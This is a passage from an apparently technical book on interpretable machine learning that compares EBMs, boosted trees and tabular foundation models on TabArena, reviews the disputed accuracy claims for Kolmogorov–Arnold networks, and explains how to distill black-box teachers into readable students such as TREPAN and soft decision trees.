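*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 137 regression tables and 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes. It counts 16 methods, but four appear in both groups, so only 12 are distinct. None is a black box in the usual sense, though k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases, comes closest. The benchmark therefore can't measure the accuracy gap, but it shows how much the choice of interpretable model matters.

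The choice of interpretable model matters a lot for predicting numerical outcomes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best. Polynomial regression and a GAM built from neural networks came next, and ordinary linear models did worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods' results overlapped. An analyst who compares a black box only with linear regression will probably overstate the accuracy gap, more for numerical outcomes than for yes-or-no ones.

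The regression ranking may favour EBMs and symbolic regression more than real data would. Its tables come from PMLB, a public collection of 271 regression problems. While screening old benchmarks, Erickson and colleagues found 118 tables generated from physics equations and 62 from "Friedman" functions, and most of these 180 tables came from PMLB. If all 180 are among PMLB's regression problems, only 91 others remain, so at least 46 of the ranking's 137 tables must be artificial, even though the benchmark was meant to remove synthetic data. The best-known Friedman function adds three single-feature terms to one pair term, which is exactly the form of a GAM with pairs.

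### How TabArena scores models

TabArena is the most useful benchmark for this question because it compares EBMs, linear models and strong black boxes under the same rules. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They dropped duplicates, tiny tables, images in tabular form, data from deterministic functions, and problems where the test cases should come from a later time or a different group. They tested each tunable model with its default settings and 200 random alternatives. The EBM's developers helped choose the range of settings for their own model, so poor tuning is less likely to have held it back.

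The leaderboard ranks models by *Elo*, a rating that chess players also use. It gives a random forest with default settings 1,000 points and adjusts the other ratings to fit the results of every pair of models on every table. If models $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of tables on which $A$ does better is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss, or 91%.

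The second measure, *improvability*, takes the size of errors into account. For one table it is

$$\frac{\text{err}-\text{err}_{\text{best}}}{\text{err}}\times100\%,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the model's error and $\text{err}_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error of any model on that table. An error of 0.20 when the best model has 0.15 gives an improvability of 25%. The leaderboard averages this over all tables, and lower is better. The error is $1-\text{AUC}$ for yes-or-no outcomes, RMSE for numerical ones, and logistic loss when there are more than two classes.

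*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a new tabular foundation model, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, when it had 99 entries. The table compares the October 2026 leaderboard with the results from June 2025. Every model except TabPFN-3.5 is shown in its tuned and ensembled version, which averages the predictions of several settings.

| Model | Elo, 2025 | Improvability, 2025 | Elo, 2026 | Improvability, 2026 |
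| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | 1,201 | 14.9% | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,446 | 9.1% | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| CatBoost | 1,489 | 7.6% | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 1,414 | 8.3% | 1,326 | 18.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | – | – | 1,859 | 7.6% |

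The EBM's improvability rose between the two dates because new models lowered the best error on many tables, not because the EBM got worse. Elo ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

TabPFN v2's rating on the 2025 leaderboard understates its performance, because the model handles at most 10,000 training rows and the leaderboard replaced its results on larger tables with those of a default random forest. On the 33 tables that were small enough, TabPFN v2 was well ahead of every other model. By October 2026, foundation models held the first 20 places, and the best explainable boosting machine (EBM) was 58th of 99.

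### From ratings to win rates

In the 2026 table, CatBoost leads the EBM by 146 points, so it should do better on about 70% of datasets. TabPFN-3.5 leads the EBM by 605 points and should do better on about 97%, or all but one or two of the 51. It should also beat CatBoost on about 93%. The best GAM is now much closer to good boosted trees than boosted trees are to the best foundation models.

These conversions are rough. Cheng and colleagues' model leads its predecessor, TabICLv2, by 115 points, which converts to winning on 66% of tables, but it won on 78%.

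The EBM, a readable model, ranks slightly above the random forest, a black box that Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001. It should beat a tuned and ensembled forest on about 61% of tables and a default one on about 81%. Its advantage is limited to classification, where it leads the forest by 117 points across 38 tables. On the 13 regression tables, it trails by 33.

### Why a win rate does not show how much accuracy is lost

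Elo counts a win the same whatever its size. On the FICO credit data, the EBM had an AUC of 0.799 and TabPFN v2 had 0.801, a difference a lender could ignore. On wind-tunnel measurements of aerofoil noise, the EBM's RMSE was 1.94 decibels and TabPFN v2's was 1.07. An engineer would probably not accept an error 80% higher.

Improvability gives a better idea of the typical loss. A model with improvability $I$ has an error of $\text{err}_{\text{best}}/(1-I)$, so the 2026 figures for the EBM and CatBoost imply a ratio of about

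$$\frac{1-0.167}{1-0.206}\approx1.05.$$

The EBM's error is therefore roughly 5% higher than CatBoost's and, by the same calculation, 16% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. On a yes-or-no problem where the black box has an AUC of 0.80, these ratios would give the EBM an AUC of 0.79 if the black box is CatBoost and 0.77 if it is TabPFN-3.5. These figures show only the order of magnitude of the gap, because they apply an average over very different tables to a single one.

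The loss is larger for numerical outcomes. By the same calculation, the EBM's error is about 4% higher than CatBoost's on the classification tables and about 7% higher on the regression tables. CatBoost's expected win rates, 64% in classification and 89% in regression, exaggerate this difference. CatBoost wins more consistently in regression, but still usually by a moderate margin.

Erickson and colleagues added no new features to TabArena's tables, so their results don't include the kind of gain that Rudin's team reported from the manhole data. TabArena also splits every table at random, whereas a hospital or a lender applies its model to future cases. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 tables, includes splits by time and by group, but none of the 41 entries that Cheng and colleagues list for it is a GAM.

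### What ensembling does to readability

The EBM in the table is an average of many EBMs. TabArena trains an EBM eight times with each setting, on different parts of the training data, and averages the results. The ensembled version also averages over several settings.

For numerical outcomes, this does no harm in principle, because the average of several GAMs is another GAM, which an analyst can draw by averaging the curves. For yes-or-no outcomes, ensembles usually average the predicted probabilities rather than the log-odds, so the result is no longer exactly a sum of curves. Models trained with different settings may also select different pairs of features, so the combined model could need many more heat maps than any of its members.

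The leaderboard doesn't report how many curves or heat maps each EBM has, but its results show that an analyst can skip the final ensembling step with little loss in performance. The EBM with a single tuned setting has a rating of 1,220 and an improvability of 21.2%, compared with 1,254 and 20.6% for the ensemble.

Sparser models stand to lose more accuracy. Most of the other models perform best when ensembled, but single trees and rule lists can't use this technique, because averaging many decision trees produces a forest. TabArena includes no single trees, rule lists or point scores, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the most readable models. Apart from EBMs and linear models, its main readable entry is APLR, which adds up curves made of straight segments. The tuned and ensembled APLR has a rating of 1,185, slightly below the EBM's.

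### Noisy and nearly noiseless tables

Rudin argued in 2025 that neural networks have made little difference on problems with noisy outcomes. The results that Erickson and colleagues published for each dataset allow a rough test of this claim. On ten of the 30 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no model reached an AUC of 0.80. Most of these ten are about people, such as whether someone will default, buy insurance or return to hospital. On five others, at least one model exceeded 0.95, so their outcomes can contain little noise. The table shows average AUCs for the tuned and ensembled models, including TabM, one of the two best neural networks in the 2025 results.

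| Model | Ten noisy tables | Five nearly noiseless tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.736 | 0.956 |
| EBM | 0.750 | 0.980 |
| CatBoost | 0.751 | 0.981 |
| TabM | 0.752 | 0.986 |

On the noisy tables, the network scores 0.001 higher than boosted trees and 0.002 higher than the EBM. These small gaps support Rudin's position, including her claim about readable models if GAMs with pairwise terms count as readable. Linear models score 0.014 lower than the EBM, so its curves and pairwise terms are worth including even when the outcomes are noisy.

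The EBM's shortfall from a perfect AUC is 38% larger than TabM's on the nearly noiseless tables, compared with 1% larger on the noisy ones. The gap on the nearly noiseless tables still looks small because both shortfalls are small. On the one that records whether airline passengers were satisfied, for example, the EBM's shortfall is 0.014 and TabM's is 0.005.

The effect of low noise is clearer in regression. The aerofoil measurements vary by about 7 decibels and TabPFN v2's error is only 1.07, so the data can contain little noise. The EBM's error is far higher. On medical insurance costs, which are much harder to predict, the EBM had an RMSE of 4,499, slightly better than CatBoost's 4,519.

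One exception among the noisy tables is JM1, which records defects in NASA software. TabPFN v2 had an AUC of 0.773 there, compared with 0.749 for CatBoost and 0.736 for the EBM. An analyst who had tried only CatBoost and the EBM might have concluded that noise prevented a higher score. Seven of the ten noisy tables were small enough for TabPFN v2, and its average lead over the EBM on them was 0.008, but two thirds of that came from JM1.

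Two tables that fall between the groups are also evidence against a simple rule that data about people favour readable models. One, from a paper Rudin co-wrote, records whether drivers would accept a coupon in various situations. On this table, the EBM had an AUC of 0.807 and TabM had 0.852. Each person surveyed judged several situations, so flexible models may have learned to recognise individuals from their answers to the background questions, which would inflate those models' scores on a random split.

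The other table records which Amazon employees received access to a resource. CatBoost scored 0.883, followed by the linear model at 0.851, TabM at 0.849 and the EBM at 0.842. The columns are mostly codes for managers, departments and roles, and CatBoost was designed to handle columns with very many categories. The gap here seems to depend more on how a model handles such codes than on whether the model is interpretable. An analyst could probably close some of the gap by replacing each code with a named quantity, such as the share of a manager's past requests that the company approved.

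It is less clear whether the newest foundation models change the accuracy gap on noisy problems. On the 38 classification tables in the 2026 leaderboard, the EBM has an improvability of 22.1% and TabPFN-3.5 has 9.2%, but these averages mix noisy tables with nearly noiseless ones, where a tiny difference in AUC can be a large percentage of the remaining error. The gains may also be smaller on noisy data. Cheng and colleagues train their model on synthetic tables and discard those with too little signal to learn from. They warn that it may therefore do worse on real tables with weak signals and a lot of noise, and they consider such tables common.

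### Making foundation models readable

A tabular foundation model takes the labelled training rows and the new row as input, and uses fixed weights to compute a prediction. Cheng and colleagues' model has about 29 million weights. Even understanding those weights perfectly wouldn't provide a rule for, say, pneumonia, because the rule also depends on the training patients.

One solution is to have the network output a readable model instead of a prediction. GAMformer, which Andreas Mueller, Julien Siems and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the training table as input and outputs the shape functions of a GAM in a single pass. Like TabPFN, it is trained on synthetic tables. The analyst no longer needs the network after that, since the curves alone determine every prediction. How the network produced the curves remains unclear, but a doctor can still inspect and correct them, as with the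 asthma term.

Mueller and colleagues found GAMformer about as accurate as other leading GAMs on classification problems, so it should trail black-box models by about as much as an EBM does. The network may find good curves faster, or from fewer rows, but the result is still a GAM, so most of the gap on the aerofoil data, for instance, would presumably remain. TabDistill also transfers what a foundation model has learned to a simpler model, and belongs with the teacher and student methods in a later section.

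Other researchers have looked for readable structure inside the networks. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that differently built foundation models end with much the same simple step, in which they compare the new row with similar training rows. Examining this step doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model is unchanged. In principle, a doctor could see which past patients contributed most to a prediction, but not why those patients counted as similar, because earlier layers that nobody can follow determine the similarity.

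For someone who wants a readable model, these foundation models may be useful in practice as a benchmark. TabPFN v2 needs no tuning, and with default settings it took about three seconds per thousand rows in Erickson and colleagues' tests. An analyst can run a current foundation model on the same splits as a tuned EBM to estimate the accuracy gap on their own table, which is more useful than an average over 51 others.

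## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and their disputed claims

EBMs were much less accurate than black boxes on nearly noiseless data such as the aerofoil measurements, where a few inputs determine the outcome through a smooth physical law. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are meant for problems like this. A GAM adds up one curve per feature, whereas a KAN passes such sums through further curves and adds the results. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the Liu of FasterRisk) presented these networks as more accurate than ordinary ones on small scientific problems and also easier to interpret, though either claim could be true without the other.

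### The theorem and its awkward curves

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov, with important steps by Vladimir Arnold, proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. If every input lies between 0 and 1, then

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Phi_0(s_0)+\Phi_1(s_1)+\dots+\Phi_{2n}(s_{2n}),\qquad s_q=\phi_{q,1}(x_1)+\dots+\phi_{q,n}(x_n).$$

For two inputs, there are ten inner curves $\phi$ and five outer curves $\Phi$. The inner curves are the same for every $f$, and only the outer ones change.

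Curves are easy to plot, which would suit a readable model, but the theorem's inner curves are too irregular for a finite table of data to determine. The proof cuts the square of possible inputs into tiny squares, and each inner sum has to send different tiny squares to separate intervals on a line. With sides of 0.001, there are about a million squares. A smoothly rising sum would spread each over an interval of roughly 0.001, so together they would need a line about 1,000 long, but the sum covers a length of only one or two. The inner curves must therefore be almost flat across most squares and climb in between, at every scale. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), by Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, recounts that Kolmogorov's own inner curves have no slope at any point and that later mathematicians proved no smooth set can replace them.

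Liu and colleagues kept the pattern of curves and sums but gave up the guarantee. They learn the inner curves afresh for each problem, build them from smooth splines, and allow any number of layers. Node $j$ in the next layer simply adds what arrives:

$$x_j^{(\ell+1)}=\sum_i \phi_{\ell,j,i}\big(x_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

In an ordinary network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each node applies a fixed curve to the sum. A KAN instead learns a separate curve for each connection. A KAN with one layer and one output is a GAM without pair terms.

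The extra layers matter because some functions can be broken down into smooth curves only in a deeper network. *Singularity Formation*, a 2026 thesis by Wang, a co-author of the KAN paper, gives an example with a function of four variables. A two-layer KAN learned wildly oscillating curves for it, while a three-layer KAN learned smooth ones and had a lower error.

### From fifteen curves to one formula

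Liu and colleagues demonstrate their procedure for making a KAN readable on data generated from $f(x,y)=\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$.

1. **Train with a sparsity penalty.** They start with two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves. The penalty grows with the average size of the curves, and also when that size is spread over many curves instead of a few.
2. **Prune.** The software deletes a middle node if its largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has an average size below 0.01. Four of the five nodes go, which leaves three curves.
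3. **Replace curves with symbols.** The user recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential, or asks the software for suggestions. For each chosen function $g$, the software finds the constants that make $c\,g(ax+b)+d$ fit the curve best.
4. **Retrain the constants.** The error falls to the computer's rounding error, and the output is $1.0e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

This example is about as favourable as possible. The data have no noise, the smallest network can represent the true formula exactly, and all three functions are in the software's library. With noisy outcomes, the error in step 4 would level off well above zero whether the formula was exactly right or only close.

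### Accuracy for a given number of parameters

In Liu and colleagues' tests, KANs fitted 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions, with lower error than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On 27 formulas from Feynman's physics textbooks, the two performed about equally. The most striking comparison was on predicting a knot's signature, a whole number, from 17 other measurements of the knot. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% accuracy, against 78.0% for a DeepMind MLP with about 300,000. But most of this apparent advantage in size came from comparing the KAN with an oversized MLP. Liu and colleagues also report that, soon after their paper's first release, another laboratory reached 80% with an MLP of only 60 parameters.

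Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of the computing resources a network needs. According to the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a KAN connection with a cubic spline on five intervals has 11 parameters and needs about 262 arithmetic operations, while an MLP connection has one parameter and needs two operations.

Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs at equal numbers of parameters and again at equal numbers of operations. MLPs did better on six of eight standard machine-learning data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets. KANs did better on seven of eight formulas at equal parameters, but at equal operations the two performed about equally well on the formulas. When they gave the MLPs spline curves at their nodes, the MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. So the KANs' advantage seems to come from using splines, and putting a separate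 curve on every connection, which is the part that matters for readability, added little accuracy. The experiment is limited because the KANs in the main runs had at most 16 nodes per middle layer, and because it reports the best test results at any point in training, which inflates the scores of both kinds of network.

Later comparisons disagree with one another:

- *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher test accuracy for KANs on nine of 12 structured data sets. If the two were equally good, one or the other would still win at least nine about 15% of the time.
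- *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found a tuned MLP slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.
- *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), a physics comparison in which a lower energy is better, gives KANs a lead of 0.0009 over an MLP with default settings. Against an MLP with a different activation function and its best learning rate, the difference was under 0.0001, and which network led depended on whether the budget was in passes through the data or in seconds.
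- Gaonkar, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, claim that KANs win every benchmark. Two of their four data sets are 15-row tables of squares and cubes, which a cubic spline can represent exactly. A third has 178 wines, and the KAN's lead of 2.1 points there would be fewer than four wines even if all of them were test cases.

The physics result probably explains much of the disagreement. Someone who leaves the MLP on default settings can easily find a KAN advantage that would disappear if the MLP were tuned.

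### More inputs

For most methods, the model size needed for a given accuracy can grow extremely fast as the number of inputs increases, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Liu and colleagues proved that KANs with cubic splines avoid this problem in one sense. If a function has a smooth KAN representation, the error shrinks like $G^{-4}$ as the number of spline intervals $G$ increases, regardless of the number of inputs.

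The "if" is doing most of the work, according to Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They consider all functions of $d$ inputs whose derivatives up to order $n$ stay between −1 and 1. A spline KAN that can approximate every one of them to within $\epsilon$ needs at least

$$c\left(\frac{\epsilon_0}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/(4n)}$$

parameters, where $c$ and $\epsilon_0$ don't depend on $d$. With $n=2$ and $\epsilon$ one sixteenth of $\epsilon_0$, this bound doubles with every two extra inputs, so it is about a million times higher for 50 inputs than for 10. The proof rewrites the KAN exactly as an MLP and applies a known kind of limit on MLPs. It covers KANs made only of splines, whereas the original design adds a fixed smooth curve to each spline. Ni and colleagues also point to theorems from before KANs existed, which show that MLPs can escape the curse too when the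 function is a chain of simple steps and the network's connections match it.

Their experiments compared KANs and MLPs on targets built from squared components, each of which used one or more of 16 inputs. KANs were far ahead when every component used a single input. When components mixed several inputs, the lead shrank sharply, and MLPs generally won at the smallest budgets, though KANs led again at the largest. The first result matters less than it seems to anyone choosing a readable model, because a target whose components each use one input is a sum of curves. A GAM would fit it as well and be much easier to read.

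KANs are poorly suited to raw pixels. When Ni and colleagues tested models with at most 5,000 parameters on handwritten digits, the KAN reached 54.8% accuracy and the MLP reached 87.5%. At 500,000 parameters, the KAN reached 97.3% and the MLP 98.6%.

### Reading a network of curves

Anyone who knows what an exponential is can read a KAN with three curves, but a KAN for an ordinary table would usually be larger. With ten features, two middle layers of ten nodes and one output, it has 210 curves. Only the first 100 take a named feature as input, and none of those leads straight to the prediction. The other 110 take unnamed sums as inputs. In Lipton's terms, a person can plot every part of the network, but most parts have no intuitive meaning. A GAM on the same table has ten curves, each showing one feature's contribution to the final score.

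Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, accept that larger KANs become hard to interpret. They found that deleting curves during training was not enough to fix this, so they also gave each layer its own output and let training choose which one to use, removing all later layers. The two methods together produced substantially smaller networks with similar or better accuracy.

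The readability of a KAN's formula can depend heavily on the user, as the knot data show. DeepMind's researchers had found a simple fraction by hand, $\lambda\mu_r/(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)$, which predicts the signature from three measurements with 83.1% accuracy. The formula from Liu and colleagues' smallest KAN reached 62.6%. The one from their largest reached 84.0%, but its nested exponentials, sines and tangents make it too complicated to serve as an explanation. Liu and colleagues found a formula close to DeepMind's, with 82.8% accuracy, only after assuming that the answer was a fraction of two polynomials.

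A formula can also predict accurately without being the true one. In a physics problem where the true boundary between two states is $\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0$, the automatic procedure returned a seven-term equation that classified 99.0% of cases correctly. Someone who didn't know the true equation would have no obvious reason to discard the four extra terms.

More than one network can also be correct for the same function. For positive inputs, $xy$ equals both $\exp(\log x+\log y)$ and $\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$, so two training runs could end with perfect predictions but different curves. An unexpected network is sometimes informative. For adding velocities in relativity, Liu and colleagues had built a five-layer network by hand, but pruning led to a two-layer one, which they recognised as a trick physicists already use. Still, the curves of one network, like a single near-optimal tree,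 may not reveal the structure of the problem.

Little evidence exists on how often retraining a KAN yields the same formula. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tries to make the extracted formula more consistent. It varies the random seed, width, penalty and amount of pruning on known physics formulas, and checks whether the extracted formula stays the same. By its own description, the work is a first step, and it covers only a limited set of formulas and seeds.

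### KANs inside language models

Language models contain feed-forward blocks, normally small MLPs, that transform the numbers representing each piece of text. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced these blocks with several kinds of KAN. For their main test, they trained four designs with about 13.8 million parameters each on BabyLM, about ten million words of child-directed and transcribed speech, using ten random seeds per design. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50%.

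| Feed-forward block | Loss on held-back text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwiGLU (modern MLP) | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Chebyshev KAN | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Rational KAN | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Plain MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The rational KAN beat the plain MLP by 0.7 points on BLiMP, which is probably a real difference, but it beat SwiGLU by only 0.1, and the plain MLP scored highest on the supplement. Every model scored at chance on EWoK, a test of world knowledge. Alves and Vicente conclude that KANs have no consistent advantage.

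The two KANs in the table keep ordinary weight matrices and share learned curves across groups of nodes, so they are also not the readable kind. The version with a separate spline on every connection scored about 59% on a shorter form of BLiMP, compared with about 63% for the four designs above. Some of that gap may be due to size, since the spline version had 15% fewer parameters than the MLP in a companion experiment.

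Larger KANs did worse than MLPs, though these were single runs. At about 125 million parameters, a KAN variant with a tiny network on each connection had a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, against 16.58 for an MLP (lower is better). At 286 million, the better of two rational KANs scored 0.890 bits per byte of text, against 0.846 for SwiGLU. The Chebyshev block was also slower, taking 5.5 times as long on a workstation graphics card as an MLP block with nearly the same amount of arithmetic.

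Alves and Vicente reconstructed and measured all 884,736 curves in the feed-forward blocks of a six-layer spline model. About 88% were clearly nonlinear and 0.4% were inactive. Removing the least active 20 to 25% barely changed the loss, while removing even 10% at random did more damage than removing the least active 30%. But an MLP tolerated almost as much pruning, so this tolerance is not specific to KANs.

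Among the 50 most active curves in each layer, 93% closely matched one of six simple functions, compared with about 63% in an untrained network. But the splines had only two intervals, which limits how complicated their shapes can be. In another round of tests, increasing the intervals from two to five reduced the share of matching curves from 97% to 19%, at a similar loss. Even a curve that matches a cubic only maps one unlabeled number to another. The curves are useful to researchers who study how such models compute, but nobody could follow a prediction through all 884,736 of them.

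### Checking a claimed gain

KANs do best on smooth functions of a few inputs with little noise, especially when a compact formula probably exists. Noorizadegan and colleagues' survey lists many successes in solving differential equations, but the KANs usually trained more slowly, and all the comparisons are with plain MLPs. It also lists a study in which KANs did no better than MLPs on non-smooth functions. For hospital or credit tables, which are noisy and may contain jumps, there is little reason to start with a KAN.

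An analyst who sees or obtains a gain can test it in several ways:

- Tune the MLP as thoroughly as the KAN, including its activation function, and try splines at its nodes. Compare the two at equal training time as well as equal parameters.
- Fit an EBM and boosted trees to the same splits, since beating an MLP says little about the accuracy gap.
- Measure the test accuracy of the final formula. Pruning and replacing curves can lower it, and the formula is what people will read.
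- Repeat the whole procedure with new seeds and a different starting width, and see whether the same formula comes back.
- Generate artificial outcomes from a known formula, using the real inputs and a realistic amount of noise, and see whether the procedure recovers it.

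## Training an interpretable student to copy a black-box teacher

Replacing a KAN's curves with symbols turns one kind of network into a formula. A more general method, *distillation*, works with any black box. The analyst trains a readable *student* on the outputs of a black-box *teacher*, hoping to keep most of the teacher's accuracy. There are five steps:

1. **Train the teacher.** Check that it is more accurate than a readable model trained directly on the data. Otherwise there is no accuracy to transfer.
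2. **Collect inputs.** These can be the training rows, other rows without known outcomes, or artificial rows.
3. **Label the inputs with the teacher's probabilities.** A patient who survived counts as 0 in the original data, but the teacher may put that patient's risk of death at 0.3.
4. **Fit the student to these labels.** Some methods mix in the real outcomes.
5. **Test the student on new cases.** Measure both its accuracy and its *fidelity*, which is how often it agrees with the teacher.

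The third step can go wrong if the teacher was given the outcomes of the rows it labels, because its probabilities will be too confident. Tabular foundation models are especially prone to this, since they take the training rows and their outcomes as input. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) divide the data into five parts and label each with a teacher that was given only the other four.

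### Replacing the teacher or describing it

An analyst may want a student to replace the teacher, or to describe a teacher already in use. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that these goals conflict, because a student can't both agree with the teacher and be right where the teacher is wrong. Zhou advised ignoring fidelity (agreement with the teacher) when judging a replacement, and ignoring accuracy when judging a description. A later section discusses whether such a description counts as an explanation.

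For two classes, simple arithmetic connects the two measures. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $f$ the fidelity, and $x$ the share of all cases in which the student is right and the teacher wrong. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the student's accuracy is

$$s=a-(1-f)+2x.$$

If a teacher has 90% accuracy and a student matches its predictions with 95% fidelity, the two disagree on 5% of cases. The student's accuracy can then range from 85%, if the teacher is right in all of those cases, to 95%, if the student is.

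The student's accuracy will usually be in the lower half of that range. If its disagreements with the teacher were unrelated to the teacher's errors, only a tenth of them would correct an error, and its accuracy would be 86%. To match the teacher's accuracy, it would have to be right in half of the disagreements. A student with 95% fidelity can be five points less accurate than its teacher, which is a larger difference than many of the gaps in earlier sections.

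A student can closely match its teacher's predictions while using different features. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of turning a forest into something readable. On a simulated problem where the outcome depended on two of 20 features, the method that best matched the forest's predictions used noticeably different features from the forest. On some numerical problems, the most typical tree in the forest used much the same features as the whole forest but made quite different predictions.

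### What a teacher can add

A teacher's probabilities can be less noisy than the original outcomes. Suppose 30% of a group of similar borrowers default. Each recorded outcome is 0 or 1, so a student trained on outcomes needs many borrowers to learn that the risk is 30%. A good teacher has already averaged over those outcomes and gives each borrower a probability of about 0.3. However, the teacher learned from the same noisy data, and the student will copy any mistakes it made.

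A teacher can also label as many new cases as the analyst wants. This especially helps trees, because each split leaves fewer cases for the next. If a tree divides 300 patients evenly, about 19 remain in each branch after four levels, which is too few to choose a fifth split reliably. A teacher could label a thousand artificial patients for that branch.

Copying can also make the search easier, at least in theory. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network faster than any known algorithm can learn one from data or queries. The algorithm needs access to the network's internal calculations and assumes that they encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way.

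A teacher can't help a student that is too simple to represent the pattern. An additive student, for example, can't learn ten-bit parity even from a perfect teacher. The form of the student matters as much as the teacher. In Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, trees with a small linear model in each leaf matched the forest most closely on 23 of 28 datasets with numerical outcomes.

Artificial cases can also make the student worse. If the analyst samples each feature separately, some rows will describe pregnant men or 20-year-olds who have smoked for 40 years. The teacher was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are arbitrary, and a small student tree may waste splits copying those predictions.

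### Copying networks into trees

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. TREPAN always extends the branch with the most potential to improve the tree's fidelity to the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, so it is extended before a branch with 10% of the cases and 30% disagreement, which scores 0.03. Each split can test whether at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold, such as two out of three symptoms. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 real or artificial cases per split, and Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits.

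The table shows test accuracy for the networks, TREPAN, and C4.5, a greedy tree algorithm similar to CART that learned directly from the data.

| Data set | Network | C4.5 | TREPAN | TREPAN's fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

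TREPAN closed between 29% and 80% of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network. Its trees also had fewer splits than C4.5's, with 10 against 155 on the protein data. TREPAN beat an algorithm that used the same kind of split without a teacher, so the gain didn't come from the splits alone.

By the formula above, TREPAN was right in 27% to 40% of its disagreements with the networks. If those disagreements had been unrelated to the networks' errors, it would have been right in only 6% to 16% of them. The trees therefore disagreed with the networks disproportionately on cases that the networks got wrong, which is why the promoter tree lost only three points of accuracy despite a fidelity of 85.7%.

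The experiment doesn't show that a readable model needs a neural teacher, because both algorithms compared with TREPAN were greedy. Craven and Shavlik also let cross-validation choose networks with no hidden units, which are just logistic regressions, so some of the "black boxes" may already have been readable.

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) made a cleaner comparison by training the same kind of tree with and without a teacher. Each node in a *soft decision tree* computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf has fixed class probabilities, and the tree uses those of the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. On the MNIST digits, an eight-level tree reached 94.45% accuracy without a teacher and 96.76% with one, which closed about half of the gap to the teacher's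 99.21%.

However, these trees are not very readable. Following one prediction means examining eight sets of 784 pixel weights, or 6,272 numbers. A person can view each set as an image, and some of these images are meaningful. In a smaller tree, for example, one node distinguished 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. But most people would struggle to combine eight such images into a reason for the prediction.

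The teacher helped less on a data set of letters described by named measurements. It raised a nine-level soft tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the teacher's own 95.9%. Breiman's CART tree had reached 87.6% on the same data without a teacher, presumably with many more leaves.

### Converting a forest into one identical tree

A forest's thresholds divide the possible inputs into boxes, and its vote is the same everywhere within a box. A single tree that gives the forest's answer for every box therefore has 100% fidelity, even on inputs that never occur. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree and proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Five thresholds on each of 17 features make about 17 trillion boxes, but the algorithm avoids checking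 most of them by reusing the solutions for smaller regions.

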